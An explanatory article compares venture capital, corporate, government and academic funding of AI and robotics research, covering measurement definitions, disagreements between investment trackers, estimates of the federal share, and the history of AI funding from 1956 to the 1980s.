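# Who funds AI and robotics research: venture capital, government, industry and academia compared

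## What counts as funding for AI and robotics research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research develops computer systems that can use language, recognise images, write software or plan actions. Robotics research develops machines that sense and act in the physical world, and AI software increasingly controls them. Both need money for salaries, equipment and large amounts of compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. This money comes from companies' own budgets, investors who buy shares in young firms, governments, universities and charitable foundations.

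The figures that newspapers and politicians quote as "AI investment" mostly come from databases that record who bought shares in which company. They leave out what large firms spend internally and what governments spend on grants, and they include billions of dollars that don't fund research.

### Research and development

National statistics offices take their definition of research and development (R&D) from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly high-income countries. The manual defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", and includes work on new applications of existing knowledge. To qualify, a project must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and able to produce results that others could reproduce or use.

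R&D comes in three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular use in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes, and must also produce some new knowledge. In the OECD's computing examples, studying the properties of general algorithms for large flows of real-time data is basic research, while studying how spammers operate in order to reduce spam is applied research. A start-up that develops researchers' code into a marketing product is doing experimental development.

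Much of what a technology company does falls outside all three. A software project counts only if finishing it depends on a scientific or technological advance. Developing a more efficient algorithm based on a new technique qualifies, but routine debugging and building a business application from known methods and existing tools do not. Compute used to train an experimental model can count as R&D, while compute used to run a model for paying customers is a production cost.

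In robotics, the line between R&D and manufacturing is awkward to draw. Building and testing a prototype counts as R&D as long as the main purpose is to improve it further. Once the tests have succeeded, building extra copies for a customer is manufacturing, even if research staff do the work. A pilot plant stops counting as R&D when it switches to normal commercial production. A robot maker's total spending can therefore rise steeply while the part counted as R&D declines.

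### Funders and performers

The funder pays for research and the performer does it. When a university laboratory works on a government grant, the laboratory is the performer and the government is the funder. A company that pays its own engineers to do research is both. A firm that commissions a study from a university and does no research itself is only a funder.

Universities' share of research is much larger when measured by who performs it than by who pays for it. Adding funders' and performers' accounts together would also count some money twice, since the same grant can appear in both a ministry's accounts and a university's. The OECD therefore advises statisticians to build totals from performers' reports. Performers know whether the money was really spent on R&D, in which year, and where it came from.

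### Expenses, capital, shares and whole companies

Four kinds of payment get mixed together in discussions of AI money.

R&D expense is the running cost of research in a company's accounts, mainly wages, materials and services. It includes the cost of renting computers, which matters for AI labs that have few of their own.

Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, data centres and chips. Part of it can be R&D. The OECD counts equipment bought for research at its full price in the year of purchase and leaves out depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading an asset's cost over its useful life. Companies, however, often include depreciation in R&D expense. Suppose a firm buys $10 billion of chips purely for research and writes them off evenly over five years. It reports $10 billion of capex at once and $2 billion of R&D expense in each of the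 five years. Adding capex to R&D expense over that period gives $20 billion, which counts the hardware twice. A company may also use the same data centre to train experimental models one month and serve customers the next, and statisticians have trouble splitting the cost of even an ordinary building between research and other work.

Venture capital (VC) is money that investors give to young private companies in exchange for shares. A start-up that issues new shares may spend the proceeds on research, but it may also spend them on advertising, office rent or customer service, or leave them in the bank for a year. When an investor buys existing shares from an early employee, the company gets nothing. A deal also puts a value on the whole company, but only the amount the company raises is new money for it to use. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $40 billion at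 a valuation of $300 billion.

The price of an acquisition goes to the company's previous owners, so it is not research funding. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to pay $6.5 billion for io, a hardware start-up. The buyer may well expand the research afterwards, but that spending appears later as its own R&D expense. Acquisitions do affect research funding, because the prospect of a sale helps draw investors into start-ups.

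### The AI Index total for 2025

The most widely cited global figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI that uses deal data from the analytics company Quid. It puts "global corporate investment" in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure.

Of that sum, $214.4 billion, or 37%, was mergers and acquisitions, which Stanford HAI defines as deals in which a buyer takes more than half of a company. Private investment made up $344.7 billion. The remaining $22.6 billion or so came from public offerings, in which a company sells shares on a stock exchange, and minority stakes, in which a buyer acquires less than half of a company's existing ownership. None of the four categories measures research. Private investment comes closest because it is mostly new money for companies, but the deal data don't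 show how much of it pays for R&D.

Some payments related to research don't fit these categories. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up making AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of Windsurf's technology. Google did not buy the company and, according to the published account, did not buy any shares in it.

The omissions are larger. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), which republishes the series, warns that the data exclude companies' internal R&D, their capital spending and public funding. Stanford HAI adds that Quid's private investment data do not account for money from Chinese guidance funds, which are state-initiated investment funds with both financial and political aims. It reports that these funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The $581.7 billion therefore overstates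 research funding, because it includes acquisitions, and understates total spending on AI.

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital formation in the European Union alone may have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital invested in AI firms worldwide that year. The method is new, and capital formation, like venture capital, is not the same as research, but the estimate suggests that data on deals between investors and start-ups capture only a modest part of the money going into AI.

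### Why trackers disagree about the same year

Even for private investment alone, published totals for 2025 differ by more than $130 billion. The database company Crunchbase counts $211 billion, according to Çelebi (2026), citing the *HumanX & Crunchbase 2025 AI Funding Report*. The OECD counts $258.7 billion, using data from the capital-markets firm Preqin, and Stanford HAI counts the $344.7 billion mentioned earlier.

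| Tracker | Total for 2025 | How it identifies an AI firm | Which deals it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | $211.0bn | AI-related industry categories | Venture funding, from seed to growth stage |
| OECD, with Preqin | $258.7bn | Preqin's categories plus keywords in company descriptions | VC, including VC from corporations |
| Stanford HAI, with Quid | $344.7bn | Four search phrases in company descriptions and websites | Private financing generally, for firms with more than $1.5m in funding |

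Data providers identify AI companies by keyword. According to Stanford HAI, Quid searches for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". The OECD's methodological note, *Preqin data*, lists more terms, including "computer vision", "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles". But Quid also searches company websites, where many software firms now mention AI. Our World in Data, in *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025), warns that Quid's approach misclassifies some companies. It may include a payroll software firm with an AI feature and miss a robot maker that describes itself only in terms of motors and grippers. Estimates of robotics funding therefore vary. CB Insights' *State of Venture 2025* (2026) gives $40.7 billion for robotics hardware and software, while the 11% that Crunchbase assigns to "deep tech/robotics" would be about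 $23 billion.

The choice of deals probably matters more for the gap between the OECD and AI Index totals. The OECD counts only VC and excludes mergers, add-on acquisitions and sales of existing shares, on the grounds that this money does not finance the start-up. Quid's private placements can be equity or debt, and the AI Index also includes private equity, which typically buys into more mature businesses. If a data-centre operator raises several billion dollars from a private equity fund, that money could therefore count in the AI Index total but not in the OECD's.

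The average deal sizes fit this explanation. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports 5,505 private investment events in 2025, with an average of $66.5 million where the amount was public. The OECD reports an average of $35.8 million, which implies roughly 7,200 deals if that average applies across its total. The AI Index total is much larger but comes from fewer, bigger deals. Without matching the two databases deal by deal, nobody can tell how much of the $86 billion difference comes from debt, private equity or the selection of firms.

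Crunchbase's lower figure is harder to explain. Crunchbase News' *North American Startup Funding Soared 46% In 2025, Driven By AI Boom* gives totals for seed through growth-stage rounds, a scope not obviously narrower than the OECD's, so much of the difference may come from how the two sources assign firms to industry categories. Small filters can also have large effects. In a breakdown of American AI funding by stage, Crunchbase News included only rounds with a series label, such as "Series A", which excluded OpenAI's $40 billion round.

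NVCA (2026), the American venture capital industry's association, counts $222 billion of AI deals in the United States alone, more than Crunchbase counts worldwide. Estimates of AI's share of all venture funding also vary. The share is 61% in the OECD's figures, 52.7% in the figures from the data firm PitchBook and NVCA cited in GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*, and "more than a quarter" in Bain & Company's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026). Bain's figure is so much lower most likely because it defines an AI company much more strictly.

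Missing and revised data also make the totals less certain. Many companies never disclose what they raised. In a separate series by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, undisclosed deals are typically around 40% of the total, and the centre estimates their value from comparable deals, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026). Databases also add deals retroactively, especially small ones, so a total for 2025 taken in January 2026 will differ from one taken a year later. Our World in Data also converts its series to 2021 dollars, which makes deals look smaller than in the original reports.

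Funding estimates differ widely for generative AI, the systems that produce text, images or code. For 2025, the OECD reports $35.3 billion and Stanford HAI reports $170.9 billion, nearly five times as much. The OECD figure is smaller than OpenAI's $40 billion round, so it cannot include all of that round. Crunchbase counted $87 billion for developers of large general-purpose models, according to Agile Brand Guide's *AI Investment Doubles to $211B as Bay Area Cements Role*.

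Labels again seem to be the cause. The OECD places the model developers Anthropic, Mistral and xAI in an industry called "IT infrastructure and hosting", which drew $109.3 billion in 2025. The OECD's categories can overlap, so these companies could also be counted under generative AI. But the generative AI tag relies on keywords, and the list in *Preqin data* includes "image generation", "chat gpt" and "style transfer" but not "large language model" or "foundation model". A lab that describes itself as an AI research company could easily fail to match. Because the OECD's five largest deals made up about a quarter of all AI venture funding that year, one missing keyword can leave tens of billions of dollars out of the generative AI total. This makes the series an unreliable measure of funding for the leading model developers.

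### Double counting and circular financing

The trackers' totals are at least separate estimates of similar quantities. A worse error is to add up figures that measure the same money at different stages.

In a hypothetical case, a cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet, buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab. The lab spends all the money renting that company's computers to train experimental models. The cloud company then uses the $10 billion to buy chips for its data centres.

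| Step | Where the $10 billion appears |
|---|---|
| Cloud company buys the lab's shares | Private investment in AI |
| Lab rents computers for research | The lab's R&D expense |
| Cloud company buys chips | The cloud company's capex |

Each entry is correct, but adding the three gives $30 billion of "AI spending" when only $10 billion has left the two companies and gone to the chip maker. Adding up revenue also counts the same money twice, because the cloud company and the chip maker each report $10 billion of sales.

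Under the OECD's rules, the research in this example comes to $10 billion, because the lab performed it and its rental bill is a current cost of R&D. The share purchase is financing, and the chips belong to a firm that rents them out, so neither adds to the total. In practice the overlap is harder to see, because the share purchase may happen in one year and the cloud bills may come over the next three.

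The example also shows circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The arrangement need not be improper, since the lab receives computing and the cloud company receives shares. But part of the supplier's sales depends on its continued investment, so an outsider who treats those sales as independent demand for AI will overestimate that demand. NVCA estimates that about 30% of AI venture capital in the United States in 2025 involved money moving in this way between model developers and hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. That would be about $67 billion of NVCA's $222 billion total.

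## How much each source pays

Companies pay for most AI research in the United States, either from their own revenue or with money from investors. The federal government probably paid for between 3% and 6% of it in 2025. Adding up the headline figures gives a government share of only about 0.6%, because those figures include hundreds of billions of dollars that companies raised or spent for other purposes.

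### The headline figures for 2025

The federal figure comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly report to Congress on computing research. For fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, it lists $2,357 million for programmes whose main subject is AI. Agencies attribute another $1,834 million to AI work inside programmes on other subjects, such as cybersecurity and large-scale data analysis. The total is about $4.2 billion. These are estimates from the budgets Congress enacted, so final spending may differ. Robotics has a separate line of $428 million, of which agencies already count about $49 million as AI. Adding the rest brings the total to about $4.6 billion.

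Private investment in American AI companies came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025. That total fits the quarterly figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, which implies about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Four quarters at that rate would total $456 billion, but spending was lower at the start of the year. Stanford HAI's figure of more than $150 billion for Google's 2025 capex doesn't fit Fitzgerald's growth rate for Google, which implies that the company spent only about $24 billion in the third quarter of that year.

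The sum is then:

$4.2 billion + $285.9 billion + $410 billion = $700.1 billion

$4.2 billion ÷ $700.1 billion = 0.6%

Private investment makes up 41% of the total and capital expenditure 59%. These shares barely depend on which federal programmes are counted. The core AI programmes alone account for 0.3% of the total, and adding all of robotics raises the federal share to 0.65%.

### Why the headline share misleads

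The federal $4.2 billion is all R&D. The private $696 billion combines all the money AI companies raised from investors with everything four very large companies spent on long-lived assets. It therefore includes spending on a lab's advertising, Amazon warehouses and data centres used to answer customers' questions. The federal figure excludes the public equivalents, such as the computers that run a tax office.

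The total also counts some private money twice because of circular financing, but removing all of the roughly $67 billion implied by NVCA's estimate would raise the federal share only from 0.60% to 0.66%.

Capex includes assets that have little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex, according to Fitzgerald, so about 35% went to the rest of the business, which includes shops and deliveries. The companies also report worldwide capex, while the federal and private investment figures cover only the United States. In December 2025, for example, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India. Google expects its servers to be useful for about six years and its data centres for between seven and 40, so one year's purchases will support several years of research and sales.

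The largest distortion comes from computers that serve customers. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) is the federal agency that surveys companies about research. Its *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* reports that companies with R&D activity spent $910 billion on capital assets in 2023, of which only $38 billion, or 4%, was for assets used in R&D. At that proportion, R&D assets would be $16 billion of the four firms' $410 billion.

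AI developers almost certainly use more of their hardware for research than the average company does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that frontier labs together used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic spent between half and three-fifths of their compute budgets on R&D that year. If other frontier labs did the same and nobody else used AI chips for research, research took less than 30% of the world's AI compute. Thirty per cent of the $410 billion in capex is $123 billion. This upper figure is rough because it leaves out research outside the frontier labs, which makes it too low, and treats all capex as AI compute, which makes it too high. Between $16 billion and $123 billion of the capex plausibly went on hardware for research.

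### Estimating research alone

Companies usually report R&D as a single expense, so their accounts don't show how much they spend on AI research. NCSES, however, asks companies how much of their R&D concerns AI.

Companies did $20.6 billion of AI R&D in the United States in 2020 and $28.9 billion in 2021. NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* reports $37.0 billion for 2022, about 5% of all business R&D. The companies paid for $33.4 billion of this themselves, and outsiders, such as other firms and government agencies, paid for the other $3.6 billion. The definition of AI R&D is broad, and manufacturers did a third of the 2022 total, including $5.1 billion by makers of semiconductors and other electronic components.

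AI research made up 9% of US companies' R&D in 2023, according to an analysis by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that appears in EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026). The article doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all the R&D that companies performed ($722 billion) or only of the R&D they paid for themselves ($635 billion). AI research came to about $65 billion in the first case and about $57 billion in the second.

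These are the best official numbers, but they are uncertain. More than half of the 2022 estimate consists of values that statisticians filled in or reweighted because companies didn't answer. In 2023 some companies stopped reporting spending that didn't meet the survey's definition of R&D, and NCSES warns that this makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable. The AI figures also cover only research done in the United States, so they leave out what American companies do abroad.

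Reaching 2025 requires an assumption about growth since 2023, and two cases mark out a reasonable range.

- **Low case: AI's share of business R&D stayed at its 2023 level.** Start from $57 billion. Total business R&D rose to $765 billion in 2024, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a series on American research statistics. For 2025, apply the 5.6% real growth that the OECD found among 60 of the world's largest R&D investors, as reported by Gibson (2026), in *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D*. The result is about $64 billion.
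- **High case: AI research kept growing at its earlier pace.** Start from $65 billion. Growth from $20.6 billion in 2020 to $65 billion in 2023 works out at about 47% a year. Two more years at that rate give about $140 billion.

The federal share follows from each:

Low case: $4.2 billion ÷ ($4.2 billion + $64 billion) = 6.2%

High case: $4.2 billion ÷ ($4.2 billion + $140 billion) = 2.9%

The growth assumption affects the answer most. Changing it roughly doubles company spending, while starting from $65 billion instead of $57 billion raises it by only 14%. The definition of federal AI research matters almost as much. Counting only the core AI programmes gives a range of 1.7% to 3.6%. A little federal money is counted twice because agencies pay companies to do research, but this is probably not much more than $1 billion and makes almost no difference.

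On the growth rates above, all American business R&D increased by roughly $86 billion between 2023 and 2025, and the high case requires AI to account for $75 billion of that. Kalyani and Li (2026) offer some support for this in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, which found that growth in R&D and capital spending at publicly traded American firms came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. But those companies also do other research. If spending on AI research had instead grown by about 76% in each of the next two years, as it did in 2023, it would have reached some $200 billion, and companies would have had to move a good deal of existing research into AI. The federal share would then be about 2%.

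The labs' spending on computing provides a separate check. According to Stanford HAI, which used Epoch AI's data, OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for R&D in 2025 and $8 billion on computing for users. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion, respectively. Together, the two companies spent $12.4 billion on computing for R&D, not including researchers' pay. That is three times the federal government's entire AI R&D budget, so public and private funding cannot be close to equal.

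The split of compute spending between research and serving users is uncertain and seems to be changing. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for serving users, which makes R&D 69% of the total. By 2025 it was 51%. Another Epoch AI estimate puts R&D compute somewhat higher in both years, at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. As more people use the models, a smaller share of compute spending goes to research, so applying the 2024 percentage to later years would overstate research spending.

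AI research depends on private money even more than American research as a whole does. Across all fields in 2024, the federal government paid for an estimated $148 billion of $792 billion in R&D (19%), measured in 2017 dollars, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Business paid for 75%, and universities, states, charities and other funders paid for the remaining 7% or so. The AI calculation leaves out this last group, so the true shares of AI funding from government and business are slightly lower than those given here.

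### Corporate budgets and investors

NCSES treats research as company-funded whether the money came from revenue or from selling shares, so its survey can't separate Google's advertising revenue from a start-up's venture capital, but company size gives an indication of the source. In 2022, companies with at least 1,000 American employees performed 84% of business AI R&D, and those with 25,000 or more performed nearly half. Most companies of that size fund themselves from revenue, so corporate budgets were the main source of AI research money that year, by a wide margin.

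Investors' share has probably risen since. OpenAI's and Anthropic's research compute alone equals 9% to 19% of the estimated company total for 2025, and both labs have raised very large sums. The blog Jason vs the Noise (2026) describes leaked accounts in which OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft for R&D. If the figures are right, OpenAI had to cover a gap of about $21 billion, well over half of its spending, with money from investors, lenders or earlier savings.

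Most of the $285.9 billion that investors put into American AI companies in 2025 can't have paid for research that year. The high estimate for all company AI research is $140 billion, less than half that amount, and big technology firms paid for much of that research themselves. The rest of the investment was spent on hardware and other costs or kept as cash.

### Tax relief

Governments also support research by giving tax breaks to companies that do it. Statisticians leave these tax breaks out of government R&D budgets, so the money is counted as the company's own spending. Gibson reports that tax incentives grew from 6% of OECD governments' support for R&D in 2000 to 18% in 2024.

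Tax relief could have a large effect on these shares because companies do nearly all the research. If it covered 5% of companies' AI research in 2025, to take a hypothetical figure, between $3 billion and $7 billion would shift from the private side to the public side, raising the public share from 3–6% to roughly 8–11%. No assumption about growth rates has as much effect. The lower range is the right one for comparing who decides what to study, because a tax credit leaves that decision with the company, while the higher range better reflects who bears the cost.

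### What has changed in 2026

Private spending has risen steeply. By October 2026, four technology companies expected to spend a total of $720–740 billion on capital expenditure that year, about 75% to 80% more than in 2025. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Together they had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.

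Research spending is growing more slowly than construction spending, though faster than before. The OECD's 60 large investors spent 13.9% more on R&D, after inflation, in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Software and computer services companies increased their R&D spending by 23%, and makers of hardware and electronics by 20%. These figures cover all kinds of R&D, but Gibson notes that the companies with the fastest growth, Nvidia, Meta and Samsung Electronics, link it to frontier AI in their reports. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If half goes to R&D, as in 2025, OpenAI will spend about six times as much on research computing as the federal government spent on all AI R&D in fiscal 2025.

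The US president's budget request for fiscal 2026, by contrast, included $2,823 million for AI R&D, a third less than the 2025 estimate. Core programmes would receive $1,834 million of it, coincidentally the same as the cross-cutting amount for 2025. A request is a poor guide to what agencies eventually spend, and the National Science and Technology Council notes that actual amounts tend to be higher in priority areas. In July 2026 the government also pledged $5 billion to boost AI in publicly funded science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Some of that may pay for using AI in fields such as chemistry or medicine rather than for research on AI.

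If company research on AI grew by 23% in 2026 and federal spending matched the budget request, the public share would fall to between 1.6% and 3.5%. If federal spending instead stayed at its 2025 level, the share would be between 2.4% and 5%.

The American figures overlap, so the rows below should not be added together.

| Source | Amount | Year | What it counts | How much is plausibly research |
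|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $4.2bn | Fiscal 2025, estimate | AI R&D, core and cross-cutting | Nearly all |
| Private investors | $285.9bn | 2025 | VC and private equity put into US AI companies | Less than half |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | About $410bn | 2025 | Worldwide capex, including non-AI assets | $16bn–$123bn |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720bn–$740bn | 2026, guidance | The same | $29bn–$222bn, at the same percentages |
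| All companies, however financed | $57bn–$65bn | 2023, from official survey | AI R&D in the United States | All |
| All companies, however financed | $64bn–$140bn | 2025, projection | AI R&D in the United States | All |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $23.1bn | 2025 | Spending on compute | $12.4bn |

### The world

The worldwide total leaves out most governments' spending. Private investment in AI companies was $344.7 billion in 2025, and the four firms' worldwide capex adds $410 billion. The US federal budget adds $4.2 billion. Chinese guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of nearly $8 billion a year. Including that average brings the public share to about 1.6%. The funds may have invested far more or less than that in 2025, and they buy shares rather than give research grants. The total still omits Chinese research grants, European programmes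 and other governments' spending. But governments would together have to spend about $40 billion a year to reach even 5% of the total.

Research spending alone is even harder to estimate. American companies received 83% of the world's private investment in AI, but their share of company research must be smaller, because the investment data exclude what established Chinese, other Asian and European companies spend internally. American R&D spending across all fields was $923 billion in 2022, only $111 billion more than China's, according to the National Science Foundation's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*.

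If American companies account for between half and 83% of the world's company AI research, and all other governments together spend twice as much on AI R&D as the US government, the public share is between about 4% and 14%. The assumption about other governments is a guess, and the result rises or falls almost in proportion to it.

### Basic research

Governments matter much more for basic research. Across all fields, the federal government paid for 41% of American basic research in 2023 and business paid for 35%, according to the National Science Foundation. Other funders, including universities and charities, paid for the remaining 24%. The federal lead has shrunk quickly since 2012, when the government paid for 52% and business for 21%.

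The calculation for AI has to use proportions from research in general. Companies spent 5.8% of their own R&D money on basic research in 2023, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*. Nonmanufacturing companies, which did two-thirds of business AI research in 2022, spent 3.8%. Applying the lower percentage to the low estimate for company AI research and the higher percentage to the high estimate gives a range of $2.4 billion to $8.1 billion for basic AI research.

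The federal budget tables don't separate basic AI research from the rest. If half of the $4.2 billion is basic, the government's share of combined government and business spending on basic AI research is 21% to 47%. The share is 34% to 64% if all of it is basic, and 11% to 30% if only a quarter is. The uncertain federal split affects these estimates at least as much as company growth does. Even the lowest estimate, 11%, is nearly twice the top of the 3–6% range for AI R&D as a whole.

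These figures are also uncertain because companies classify their own research. A study of why large neural networks learn what they do might be counted as basic research at a university but as "development" at a lab that hopes to use the answer in its next model. If AI companies report much of their fundamental work as development, business pays for more basic research than these figures suggest, and the public share is lower.

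## How AI research moved from public to private money, 1956 to 2022

The US government, especially its defence department, was the main funder of AI research at American universities for about half a century. Companies helped start the field in the 1950s, returned on a large scale in the 1980s, and took the lead after 2012, when AI became more profitable and far more expensive.

### Dartmouth and the first funders

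In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College the following year. One of them, the mathematician John McCarthy, used the name "artificial intelligence" in the proposal, and the field is now usually dated from the workshop. The foundation's officers were sceptical but gave $7,500 (roughly $90,000 in 2026 prices), according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council history of public support for computing. The grant mainly covered the academics' summer pay and expenses, while companies paid for their own staff.

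Two companies had already done much to make the workshop possible. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, published two papers in 1950 on how a machine could play chess. He brought McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, another applicant, to Bell Labs in 1953. The fourth applicant, Nathaniel Rochester, designed computers at IBM. The National Research Council doubts that the foundation would have taken much notice of McCarthy without Shannon.

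Public money also funded AI research from the beginning. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell came to Dartmouth to report on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and that many regard as the first successful AI program. The US Air Force had paid for nearly all of it through the RAND Corporation, a research institute the Air Force had set up.

IBM was the first large backer to lose interest. It had welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories after the workshop, and Rochester helped him develop LISP, which became the main programming language of AI research. But around 1960, an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI. Work on chess and draughts continued on a small scale.

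### ARPA's open-ended support

AI funding grew sharply after 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a defence department agency for high-risk research, opened an office for computing. Its first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, argued that AI was a key to better military command systems, but he interpreted this broadly enough to cover theorem proving and language. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a computing programme called Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. That was about $770,000 a year, roughly a hundred times the cost of the Dartmouth workshop. ARPA also built up large AI groups at Stanford and at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University.

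ARPA chose which researchers to fund and let them decide what to work on. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the agency commissioned and later stopped funding, describes a small staff who knew the researchers personally and could approve a proposal within weeks. Newell, by then at Carnegie, recalled that his group described its plans to ARPA only in general terms. Once the grant arrived, he said, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

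This arrangement suited a field whose projects took a decade to produce anything useful, and it trained many of the people who later ran AI research elsewhere. It also concentrated public money in a few universities and depended heavily on personal ties. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the Project MAC proposal, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman found little contemporary criticism of such dealings, partly because the research was so productive. But researchers with other ideas about AI had few comparable sources of money, so a change of mind at one agency could affect most of the field.

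### The first funding collapse

Machine translation was the first area of AI research to lose government funding. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which government agencies had set up to assess their own spending, reported that computer translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. The agencies, which had spent about $20 million on machine translation, then stopped most of this funding, and American work in the field shrank for more than a decade. ARPA's AI laboratories worked mainly on other problems and kept their funding.

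In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the defence department to basic research with "direct and apparent" military use. The amendment had more to do with the Vietnam War than with AI, as many Americans had come to distrust the military's influence over universities. Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the department kept its new policies. In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. The agency had also given AI a separate budget line, which made the spending easier for officials and politicians to question. According to the National Research Council, the main AI laboratories lost little money at this stage, but they had to write more reports and promise more tangible results.

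In Britain, doubts about AI itself led to the cuts. The government's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, to survey the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill argued that AI's successes came from older disciplines, and he was especially harsh on robotics. The government then withdrew most of its support for AI research outside a few universities.

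The influence of Lighthill's report in the United States is disputed. A defence department panel that included leading AI researchers raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built an early mobile robot called Shakey. But Saul Amarel, a computer scientist who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country".

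George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, probably mattered more. He demanded milestones and military uses from every project. At the start of the 1970s, about 60% of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40% to applied research. Under Heilmeier, those proportions roughly reversed. He also held the office's budget flat while inflation was high.

Under the new approach, for example, DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years from 1971 on speech recognition systems meant to understand 1,000 words of continuous speech. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled the details of the test in advance. Some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency cancelled the planned second phase.

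In both countries, governments were the first to withdraw money from AI, and companies had little invested in it to withdraw. Some companies that did have programmes continued them, as IBM did in speech recognition.

The computing historian Thomas Haigh rejects the popular name for this period, the "first AI winter". In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. Membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to his lecture slides, but membership is weak evidence about budgets. AI probably spread to more universities while the few laboratories that ARPA had funded on easy terms lost some of their freedom, and robotics and machine translation lost much more.

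### The expert-systems boom and the second collapse

Business interest revived with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a large set of if-then rules. One of the first, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of chemical compounds. A Stanford team began it in 1965 with money from NASA, later received ARPA support, and took almost ten years to develop it. By the early 1980s, companies hoped to use such programs to preserve the knowledge of retiring employees. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, helped start two expert-system firms. About twenty computer scientists each invested a few thousand dollars in one of them, Teknowledge.

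Governments then added much larger sums. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers for AI, and spent more than ¥50 billion on it. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, used the project to argue for more American spending, warning that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, worth £350 million in government and industry money.

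The United States responded with DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which spent $1.0 billion between 1983 and 1993 on top of the agency's regular computing research. Kahn wanted to build up general capabilities and see where they led. His director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would pay only for products, so DARPA promised a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. About 60% of the money went to industry, and the National Research Council credits the programme with attracting a great deal of corporate investment and venture capital to AI. In a second article in Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls the result a "government-funded AI bubble".

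Federal figures show how quickly public spending grew:

| Year | Federal funding for AI research, including Strategic Computing | Share for applied research |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $106m | 58% |
| 1985 | $157m | 60% |
| 1986 | $252m | 68% |
| 1987 | $257m | 67% |
| 1988 | $274m | 69% |

The commercial market failed while these figures were still rising. The first companies to fail made LISP machines, expensive computers designed for AI programs. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) studies two of them, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. Ordinary workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, soon did the same work for less money.

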